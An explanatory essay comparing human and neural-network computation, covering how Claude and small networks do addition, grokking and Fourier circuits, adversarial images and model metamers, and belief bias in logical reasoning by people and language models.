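They tested the account by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the feature for a last digit of 6, the exact path shut down and the estimate stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. Reversing the features for rough size suppressed the estimate and left the last digit alone. Reversing the feature for a last digit of 9 gave a less neat result: the model answered 91, although two numbers ending in 6 should give a total ending in 2. The researchers warned against reading much into the exact values.

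A cleaner test came from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model predict the year of publication. That year is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as their account implied it would.

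The researchers also traced the computation in the conversation where Claude wrote that it had carried the 1. They found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. Its account was partly right, because a stored fact about 6 and 9 does supply the last digit, but nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do the sums "in its head" without such a guide.

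The press found both the method and the false account weird. TechSpot described Claude as "concealing its actual, bizarre reasoning process", but the experiment gave no sign that Claude had access to its method, and a system can't conceal what it has no access to. The PC Gamer article that the forum readers were discussing, *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work*, called the method "very, very odd" and said it was why language models are terrible at basic mathematics, even though the method gave the right answer. The researchers wrote more mildly that parts of the strategy were a bit different from the standard methods, and invited readers to try the sum in their heads and compare.

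### How people add in their heads

People don't have a single way of doing this sum. In 2008, Patrick Lemaire and Laurence Arnaud asked younger and older adults to solve two-digit additions and to describe what they did, and they distinguished nine strategies. For 36 + 59, someone might do any of the following:

- add 30 and 50, add 6 and 9, and combine 80 with 15
- add 50 to 36 to get 86, then add 9
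- add 60 to 36 to get 96, then take away 1
- picture the numbers in columns and carry, as on paper.

An average over many people or sums can hide the different methods people use. Robert Siegler showed in 1987 that children's average solution times fitted a theory in which they always counted on from the larger number. But the children reported using this method in only about a third of the trials, and the theory fitted the times well only in those trials.

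Brain damage can impair exact arithmetic while sparing some ability to approximate. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen described a man with a large injury to the left side of his brain who couldn't decide whether 2 + 2 was 3 or 4. But he consistently preferred 3 to 9, so he still had some idea of the answer's size. In 1999, Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues found a similar division between exact and approximate arithmetic in healthy people. They taught people who spoke both Russian and English a set of sums in one language and tested them in the other. People were slower in the untrained language when they had to pick the exact answer, but not when they had to pick the closest approximation. Exact sums also produced more activity in brain areas linked to language, while approximate sums produced more in areas linked to space and quantity.

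Healthy adults seem to use rough size and simple number properties when they check a sum. Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia found in 1978 that people reject a badly wrong answer faster than a slightly wrong one. Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford reported in 1984 that people are also quicker to reject an answer that is odd when it should be even. Checking whether a number is odd or even uses its remainder after division by 2, and its last digit is likewise its remainder after division by 10.

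The forum reader's claim to add like Claude is therefore broadly plausible, since people do estimate and do use last digits. But these experiments don't show anyone reaching 95 by combining an inexact "about 92" with a final 5. The most similar common strategy is to round 59 up to 60, add to get 96, and then subtract 1. This also produces a number close to the answer along the way, but 96 is the exact sum of 36 and 60, and subtracting 1 corrects it exactly.

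Adults can often describe these strategies, but their reports are less reliable for sums that feel automatic. Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft found in 2001 that adults changed how often they reported remembering an answer when the instructions hinted at which strategies interested the researchers. Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot have argued from response times that adults solve very small sums, such as 3 + 2, by counting so fast that they mistake it for memory. Other psychologists dispute this, and asking people how they did it can't resolve the disagreement.

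Children sometimes misdescribe their arithmetic in much the same way as Claude does. Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation. Nearly nine in ten children began using the shortcut before they reported it. They answered too quickly to have added and subtracted, but said they had done both. Like Claude, they described the method taught in school. Most of them, unlike Claude, soon noticed the shortcut and could explain it.

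### A small network that adds on a clock

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, so their arithmetic is hard to isolate. Researchers have a much more complete account of small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

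The finished network turns each number into a position on a circle, described by a cosine and a sine. To add two numbers it combines their angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is the angle by which the position moves when a number goes up by 1. The network then scores every possible answer c by adding up waves with several different values of w:

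score(c) = Σ cos(w(a+b−c)).

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every wave peaks at the correct answer. At other answers, the waves are out of step and tend to cancel.

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum, 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives the sine, (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

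With one wave, the right answer scores only slightly higher than one o'clock and three o'clock. The table adds two faster waves, which turn 90 and 150 degrees for each hour.

| Answer | 30° an hour | 90° an hour | 150° an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
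| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The network in the main experiment relied on five waves, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns as a number goes from 0 to 113. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2. With only the slowest possible wave, the two scores would differ by less than 0.002.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account by intervening on the network as well as reading its weights. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five waves. This sum accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the original scores, and its error on unseen pairs was about a fifth of the network's. The trained network therefore behaves like a slightly noisy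 version of the sum.

The discovery also showed that grokking is more gradual than the sudden jump in accuracy suggests. The waves had been growing stronger well before the jump, while memorised answers still interfered with them. Accuracy rose when training removed those answers.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the method a "clever algorithm". Nanda and colleagues describe the regular waves as surprising, meaning that such a pattern was unlikely to have arisen by chance. Neither description compares the method with how people add.

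### The pizza variant

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with different settings. They found that some also put numbers on circles but combined two numbers by taking the midpoint between their positions, instead of multiplying the cosines and sines as the identities require.

On the clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 is halfway from the centre to 7. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 1, directly opposite 7. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoint of every other pair that makes 2 also falls on the line through 1 and 7. The network can therefore work out the answer from which slice of the disc the midpoint is in, hence the name "pizza".

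The method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The numbers 10 and 4 also make 2, but they are on opposite sides of the face, so their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. In general the score from each wave is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

and the first factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. Several circles solve the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The factor also gives researchers a test. If a network's confidence depends on how far apart a and b are, it is probably using the pizza method.

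The method a network learns depends partly on attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. The clock method requires multiplying two signals, which attention can do. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the clock method, while networks whose attention could not respond to the input tended to use the pizza method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) assumed the trigonometric method in its analysis because its networks had attention.

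How different the methods are depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that researchers mistook differences between individual neurons for different algorithms. According to the paper, all these networks break the problem into several coarse versions, each of which narrows down the answer, and then find the answer that agrees with all of them.

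### Helices and heuristics in language models

A language model has to do ordinary addition, in which 60 + 60 is 120 and doesn't wrap round. Even so, Kantamneni and Tegmark found something like the clock method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Attention brings the helices for the two numbers together, and later layers produce the helix for their sum.

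For 36 + 59, adding positions 6 and 9 on the circle of ten gives position 5, which is the last digit of the answer. On the circle of five, 1 and 4 give 0, and on the circle of two, 0 and 1 give 1. On the circle of a hundred, 36 and 59 give 95, but neighbouring numbers are so close together that this circle is mainly useful for rough size. The helix therefore contains both ingredients that Anthropic found in Claude, the last digit and the rough size.

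Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found a "bag of heuristics" spread over many neurons rather than a single procedure. One neuron might be active when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when a number leaves a certain remainder after division. Each active neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its condition. No neuron is reliable on its own, but usually only the correct answer fits the conditions of most of the active neurons.

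The two accounts may describe the same computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how models represent numbers, while Nikankin's team started with what individual neurons do. A neuron that responds only when a repeating wave is high will seem to follow a rule about remainders, and one that responds to a slow wave will seem to follow a rule about size. Anthropic's researchers found features of both kinds in Claude and regarded them as broadly consistent with both papers. But some of Claude's features, such as those for totals that begin with a particular digit, don't fit the wave description, so the helix probably leaves out part of what the models do.

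In June 2024, nine months before Anthropic's account of how a model adds 36 + 59, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues published *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They reported that some layers of a language model approximate the size of a sum with low-frequency waves, and others work out remainders with high-frequency ones. Anthropic's two natural guesses, a memorised table and the method taught in school, didn't include this possibility. A specialist who had read Zhou's paper should have given it a substantial probability, and so been less surprised by Anthropic's result.

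A model can also get the rough size of an answer right but its last digit wrong, much as Dehaene and Cohen's patient could estimate but not calculate exactly. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) asked Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2, all early open models, to multiply without writing out any steps. For 592 × 392, both versions of Llama 2 confidently gave the first digit of 232,064, but they produced the final 4 in only about 20 per cent of samples, even though it depends only on 2 × 2.

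Gambardella and colleagues call the models' success on the first digit surprising because finding that digit generally requires the whole multiplication. That is true only in the worst case, which is rare. As they also point out, rounding the problem to 600 × 400 gives the correct first digit. Someone who had thought of the task as estimation would have been less surprised. The models' weakness on the last digit is harder to explain. They did better on it when given the correct earlier digits, even though it doesn't depend on them. For problems with two five-digit numbers, Mistral's average confidence in the correct last digit rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

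### Why training produces waves

After researchers had worked out how the small networks add, theorists asked why training should lead to waves. Part of the answer is that no number has a special role in clock addition. Moving either input forward by one moves the answer forward by one, wherever the inputs start. Waves suit this symmetry because a shifted wave is a mixture of the original cosine and sine. A neuron tuned to one frequency can therefore handle every pair of numbers in the same way, whereas a table of memorised sums has to store each pair separately.

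The rest of the answer comes from training. Nanda and colleagues penalised large weights, and found that grokking did not occur without some restriction of this kind. The penalty favours networks that achieve clear answers with small weights. Theorists measure how clear the answers are by the margin, the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the pair of numbers where that gap is smallest. For weights of a given total size, a larger margin is better.

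Depen Morwani and colleagues worked out the best possible margin for a simple case, in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2023). Their network had one hidden layer, and each neuron squared its input. Squaring is useful because

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))² = cos²(wa) + cos²(wb) + 2cos(wa)cos(wb),

and the last term contains the product that the clock method needs. They proved that in a network with the largest margin, every neuron uses a single frequency. Such a network has waves because nothing else achieves as large a gap with the same weights. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extended this kind of analysis to sums of more than two numbers.

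*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) used a related idea to explain why the waves appear late. Memorising is quick to learn but needs larger weights with every extra example, whereas the weights needed for the waves stay about the same size. The theory implied that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it continued training on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this. Someone who had seen only ordinary grokking would hardly have expected that result.

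These theories have limits. In the network that Morwani's team analysed, the best solution uses every available frequency, which would be 56 for numbers up to 112, but the network in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment used five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes the same contrast between simple networks and ones with attention. The theorem also describes only the best solution, which training doesn't always find. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* says that a full theoretical account of how language models do modular addition is still out of reach.

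Multiplication modulo a prime once seemed to be an exception. Networks learned it, but researchers who looked for waves found a jumble of every frequency and concluded that the method was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were looking for waves with the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. So 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, and multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. This matches the usual method, since 2 × 4 is 8, which leaves 1 when divided by 7. If the numbers are put in the order of these powers, the jumble becomes a few clean frequencies, and the network is adding on a clock again. In this case the confusion came from the researchers' method of analysis. People also multiplied by adding for centuries, using tables of logarithms and slide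 rules.

### Whether the theory removed the surprise or the strangeness

For modular addition, the theory has removed most of the surprise. In January 2023, a researcher could reasonably have thought it unlikely that a network would learn to add using trigonometry. Someone who now knows the argument from symmetry should expect waves wherever a network with restricted weights learns a task of this kind. Later results also fit the argument, so it isn't only an explanation after the fact. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) looked for an equivalent of rotations in networks trained on other operations, such as combining reorderings of a list. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures. How many waves a given network uses, and which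 ones, can still be surprising.

The theory gives much weaker grounds for expecting waves in language models, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap round and a language model learns it from text written for other purposes. The circles of 2, 5 and 10 probably come from the decimal system, since 2 and 5 are the factors of 10. But this explanation came after the finding, and nobody has derived the helix from a language model's training the way Morwani's team derived waves for the simple network.

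The theory leaves the strangeness untouched, and the comparison with people comes out differently at each of Marr's levels.

| Method | What it computes | Procedure, compared with people's | Parts that carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's two paths | Ordinary sums | Similar in outline, different in detail | Features spread over many layers |
| Clock | Sums that wrap round | Like turning a clock hand, but on several dials at once | Attention and neurons, which multiply waves |
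| Pizza | Sums that wrap round | No known human counterpart | Neurons, with no need for attention to multiply |
| Helix | Ordinary sums | Uses size and last digit, but places them on circles | Attention gathers the numbers and neurons combine them |
| Bag of heuristics | Ordinary arithmetic | Like people's quick checks, but with many at once and no main method | Many neurons, each with a small effect |

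At the computational level, the language models do the same task as people when they add. The small networks add modulo 113, which few people ever need to do, and someone who did would probably add normally and subtract 113 if necessary. The clock method seems alien partly because we are comparing a network that does one task with people who do another. When people do have to wrap round, such as when working out what time it will be in five hours, some picture the clock hand turning, which is also a rotation.

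People and networks differ mainly in the algorithms they use. A person who pictures a clock turns one hand through the hours in order. The network uses five dials, and on each, consecutive numbers are far apart. On the dial with 52 turns, adding 1 moves the hand almost halfway round. No psychologist has reported a person doing this, or finding a sum from the midpoint of two positions. Claude's method is less strange than either of these, because people also use rough size and remembered pairs of digits. But people usually work through a few exact steps in order, whereas Claude runs an inexact path and an exact one at the same time. This difference is too small to justify calling Claude's method "way weirder", but it does mean that people don't add in precisely this way.

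At the implementation level, every network in the table differs from a brain and from the other networks. Whether a network uses the clock or the pizza procedure depends partly on whether its attention can multiply. The physical design can therefore influence the procedure, but it doesn't determine it, since the same kind of hardware runs both.

Answers alone, even wrong ones, may not show whether a model adds by a human procedure or a strange one. A person who adds 36 and 59 in columns and forgets to carry gets 85. Suppose a model chose its answer using only the helix's four circles, weighted equally. The correct answer, 95, would score 4, while 94 would score only 1.1. The highest-scoring number below 95 would be 85, with 3.8, because it matches 95 on every circle except the largest. The model would therefore be liable to make the same mistake as the person, although it has no carrying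 step to forget.

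## The same tests given to people and to networks

A person and a network can make the same mistake by different procedures, as with the two ways of reaching 85. They can also give different answers for reasons that have little to do with how they solve the problem. One may have had less time, vaguer instructions or fewer answers to choose from. Researchers have to rule out such differences in test conditions before calling a network strange because it fails a test that people pass.

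### Conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when a situation calls for that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Psychologists use this distinction to compare adults with infants and animals. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. When researchers showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, the infants stared longer at the floating ones. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign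 Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax.

Firestone proposes three adjustments for comparing people with machines. Researchers can limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The first adjustment suits viewing conditions, because people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while a network receives every part of a picture equally sharply. The second suits answer options, because a network trained on a fixed list of labels has to pick one of them, even for a picture of nothing in particular, whereas a person can say "some grey bars on a swirly background".

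Differences in instructions can also affect the comparison. Earlier research had suggested that language models handle nested clauses less reliably than people do. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen pointed out that only the people had received instructions and training. When he gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the people's training, they consistently did better than the people had. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people might have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

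Researchers can also misjudge human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine a machine's performance sceptically but rarely examine the human performance they compare it with. It calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", scoring a nonhuman against an exaggerated view of human ability. Firestone gives a similar warning about Brain-Score, a system that ranks networks by how closely they match human behaviour and brain recordings. A small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour, despite having a human brain.

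Other researchers make the opposite mistake and assume, before running any experiment, that language models have human-like traits. Adrian de Wynter of Microsoft found this assumption in 57 per cent of the hundreds of computer science papers he peer-reviewed over two years, according to IBM's *A Microsoft researcher sent some goats on a mission* (2026). Of the papers that set out to study such traits, 77 per cent concluded that the models have them. He saw only the papers that happened to reach him, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

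### Adversarial images

The best-known case of a network failing where people succeed is the adversarial image, which someone has altered or constructed to make a network mislabel it. A network may label a slightly altered image of an orange "power drill" and one of a daisy "jaguar", although a person may see no change. Wieland Brendel and colleagues called this an "astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines".

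The usual way to make such an image resembles training in reverse. Training keeps the picture fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the error:

new picture = old picture + ε · sign(gradient).

The gradient shows whether to raise or lower each number in the picture, and ε is the size of the change, which can be tiny.

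Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect on a network because the effects of many small changes can add up. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a network multiplied each number by a weight of the same size, some positive and some negative, and added up the results. Random changes to the numbers would mostly cancel out. If an attacker chose whether to raise or lower each number, the changes could all push the total the same way, and move it about √150,528, or 388, times as far as typical random changes of the same size. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in roughly this way. Someone who has seen random speckles barely affect a network may therefore be badly wrong about the effect of chosen ones.

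The calculation doesn't explain what the network is responding to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that it responds to patterns that are really in the pictures but that people don't use. They altered photographs slightly so that a network misnamed them, then relabelled each photograph with the network's mistake, so an obvious picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It chose the right one of ten categories about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 95 per cent for a network trained normally.

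The new network could only have learned to recognise real cats from the tiny alterations, since everything else in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. So the alterations must contain patterns also found in real photographs of cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that networks trained on pictures without these fragile patterns were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. It also raises the question of whether people would use the patterns if they could see them.

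On this account, adversarial images are strange but shouldn't be very surprising. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people notice it.

### Guessing the network's label

Some adversarial images are made without starting from a recognisable picture. A network may call a set of slanted lines a "baseball", or something like coloured television static an "armadillo". The researchers who created one set called its images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether people could still work out what the network would call such images.

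In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images. For each one, they chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from another image, and they picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time. They might have been only matching colours, choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" because the blob was golden, so the next experiment had people choose between the network's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Later experiments offered more options and used other kinds of image.

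| Task | People who matched the network above chance | Images matched above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 79% |
| Name the image oneself, from the same 48 | 90% | 81% |
| Match a label to one of eight "static" images | 81% | 100% |
| Say which other digit an altered digit looks like | 89% | 73% |

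These percentages can overstate the agreement between people and the network, because they count people and images that beat chance by any margin. With 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the network on one image out of 48 on average, so two matches would count as above chance, and about 26 per cent of random guessers would get at least two. The actual figure of 88 per cent is clearly higher than luck would produce, but it doesn't measure how often people agreed with the network.

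*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed the data and ran five further experiments. It found much weaker and more variable agreement than Zhou and Firestone had suggested, and none for some well-known kinds of adversarial image. Its peer reviewers pointed out that the reanalysis still showed agreement significantly above chance. They also asked for clearer wording so that nobody would think Zhou and Firestone had miscalculated their statistics.

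The answer options therefore explain part of the original difference between people and networks. A network that labels a pattern "crossword puzzle" has no option for "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one", and many people limited to the same options choose the same label. How much the difference shrinks under these limits depends on which images the researchers choose.

### Tiny changes that influence people

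Viewing conditions explain another part. Some adversarial changes are too small to alter even one brightness level on an ordinary screen, so the screen doesn't show them. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by adding a model of the human retina to the networks they attacked, so that a change had to survive the blurring that happens in the eye. When they altered a picture of a cat so that these networks called it a dog, the picture gained features that looked dog-like to people too, and people who saw it only briefly tended to call it a dog.

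Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that images altered to mislead a network can also influence people, even without very brief flashes or visible changes. People looked at two versions of one picture, such as a vase, each altered to push a network towards a different answer, and chose which looked more like a cat. Neither looked anything like a cat, and people typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. Yet they chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

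An effect like this is easy to miss. If people chose the "cat" version 53 per cent of the time, researchers would need roughly 2,000 choices to have a good chance of detecting the preference. Most people had formed their opinion by looking at a few adversarial pictures and seeing nothing odd, and nobody would discover the preference that way.

The experiment weakens the claim that people are immune to these patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are probably both sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images. But the effect is much weaker in people. The change that makes a network confidently call a vase a cat only biases a person's choice when they have to make one.

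### Model metamers

Adversarial images look the same to people but different to a network. Jenelle Feather and colleagues looked for the reverse in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. A screen shows a yellow banana by mixing red and green light, and the eye can't distinguish this from the yellow light of a real banana.

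To make a model metamer, the researchers fed a network a natural image and recorded its activations at one layer. They started with noise and gradually adjusted it until it produced almost the same activations at that layer. The later layers processed both images in nearly the same way, and the network gave them the same label.

People looked at each metamer and chose one of 16 categories for it. They could often recognise metamers made from a network's early layers, but often couldn't recognise those from late layers at all. The same happened with networks that process sound. Changes to the networks' design and training made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't remove the discrepancy.

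The adjustments that helped with adversarial images don't help much with metamers. People already chose from a short list of answers, and the differences between a metamer and the original picture were large enough for anyone to see. The network had discarded information that people use to recognise things.

A network's metamers were often unrecognisable to other networks too, and people tended to recognise the ones that other networks recognised. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that other networks don't, and that the task doesn't require it to ignore. Nobody can run the equivalent test in the other direction, because that would mean recording all the activity in a late stage of a person's visual system and building an image to match. Human metamers of this kind might be just as unrecognisable to a network.

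### Shapes, fragments and relations

Fairer tests have changed the verdict on several other differences in vision.

| Difference first reported | What happened later |
|---|---|
| People suddenly fail to recognise an object when a picture fragment becomes slightly too small, but networks fail gradually | Networks also failed suddenly when researchers chose fragments that suited networks |
| People call a cat-shaped object with elephant skin a cat, but many networks call it an elephant | Networks preferred shape after training on pictures in which texture was no guide |
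| People easily see whether two shapes are the same, but nine networks did little better than guess | Some later networks learned the relation and applied it to new kinds of picture |

In the first case, the original researchers had chosen the fragments by testing people. People and networks still need different fragments, so they rely on different details, but both can depend on a few crucial ones. In the second case, the networks were able to use shape but hadn't needed to.

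Firestone regarded the third difference as deep because none of his adjustments could explain it. Networks and people had the same two answers to choose from, and blurrier vision would hardly have helped the networks. But in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues found that some networks with a newer design and broader training could learn the relation almost perfectly. So the difference didn't hold for neural networks in general. A fair test only establishes a difference between people and the networks that took it, which in this case were nine networks of one type.

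In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), Paul Gavrikov and colleagues gave vision-language models pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. By changing only the wording of the prompt, they could move the share of answers based on shape from 49 to 72 per cent. People rely on shape about 96 per cent of the time, so instructions explain part of the difference between models and people, but no prompt they tried eliminated it.

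In an odd-one-out test used by Changde Du and colleagues, people and models saw three objects from a set of 1,854 and chose the one least like the others. Their paper, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), reports that 4.7 million choices by the models revealed 66 underlying dimensions, many of them similar to those behind people's choices. People also organise what they see at several levels, from fine distinctions to broad ones such as living and non-living. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, reports that the vision models tested didn't capture all of these levels, but that further training on simulated human judgements brought them closer to people.

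These studies used models older than the leading systems of 2026. Outsiders can repeat the odd-one-out test on any newer model that answers questions. The metamer test, which found the most persistent difference between people and networks, is harder to update. Making metamers requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude.

### Belief and logical judgement

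Language models might be expected to do better than people at formal logic, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject, and people find the subject hard to ignore. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from two premises. One argument was that no cigarettes are inexpensive, some addictive things are inexpensive, and therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is valid, and its conclusion is easy to believe. If "cigarettes" and "addictive things" are swapped throughout, the argument is still valid but concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive.

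The table shows how often people accepted each kind of conclusion.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People were more likely to accept an invalid argument for something they believed than a valid argument for something they didn't. Belief raised acceptance by 33 percentage points when the argument was valid and by 61 when it wasn't.

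Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested people and language models on such arguments in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). Like people, the models were more accurate when the logic agreed with what they had learned about the world. The models' confidence in their answers was also related to how long people took to respond.

The resemblance between people and models was weaker on the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7. The right choice is D and 7, since only a card with a D and a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, or D alone. Large models did much better than people and didn't share their distinctive pattern of errors.

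Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues also found both similarities and differences between people and models in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024). In Google's PaLM 2 family, larger models were more logical than both smaller ones and people. But even the largest made some mistakes typical of people. For example, the order of the terms in an argument influenced their answers, although order doesn't affect validity.

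*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), by Leonardo Bertolazzi, Sandro Pezzelle and Raffaella Bernardi, investigated the cause inside the models. It found that models represent validity as one direction in their activations and plausibility as another, and that the two directions are similar. If the angle between them is θ, then moving the activations a distance s along the plausibility direction also moves them

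s · cos θ

along the validity direction. With directions at right angles, cos θ is zero and plausibility has no such effect. With an angle of 45 degrees, about 70 per cent of the movement carries over, so a plausible conclusion registers as partly valid.

Interventions supported this account. Pushing activations along the plausibility direction changed the models' judgements of validity, and pushing them along the validity direction changed judgements of plausibility. Belief effects were stronger in models where the two directions were more alike. Separating the directions reduced these effects and improved accuracy.

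Psychologists often attribute this bias in people to a quick, intuitive response that slower reasoning may or may not correct. The bias is stronger when people have to answer quickly. A model that answers immediately is therefore best compared with a person in a hurry, and a model that writes out its reasoning with a person who has time to think. Nobody knows whether the brain mixes up validity and plausibility in a similar way to these models. The failure is familiar, and would mainly surprise someone who expected software to handle logic the way a calculator handles arithmetic.

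### How Claude judges that bananas are yellow

People have described another finding about truth in much stronger terms. *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens* (MIT Technology Review, January 2026) reported that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another for the fact that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told the magazine that asking why a model contradicts itself is like reading a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, and asking "What does the book really think?"

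The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* added that the mechanisms "aren't connected to each other" and that expecting human-like coherence from a model might be a fundamental category error. Jeffrey wrote in TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that the model treated "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red" as fundamentally different kinds of problems. This separates judging a true statement from judging a false one, whereas the first version separated knowing a fact from judging a statement.

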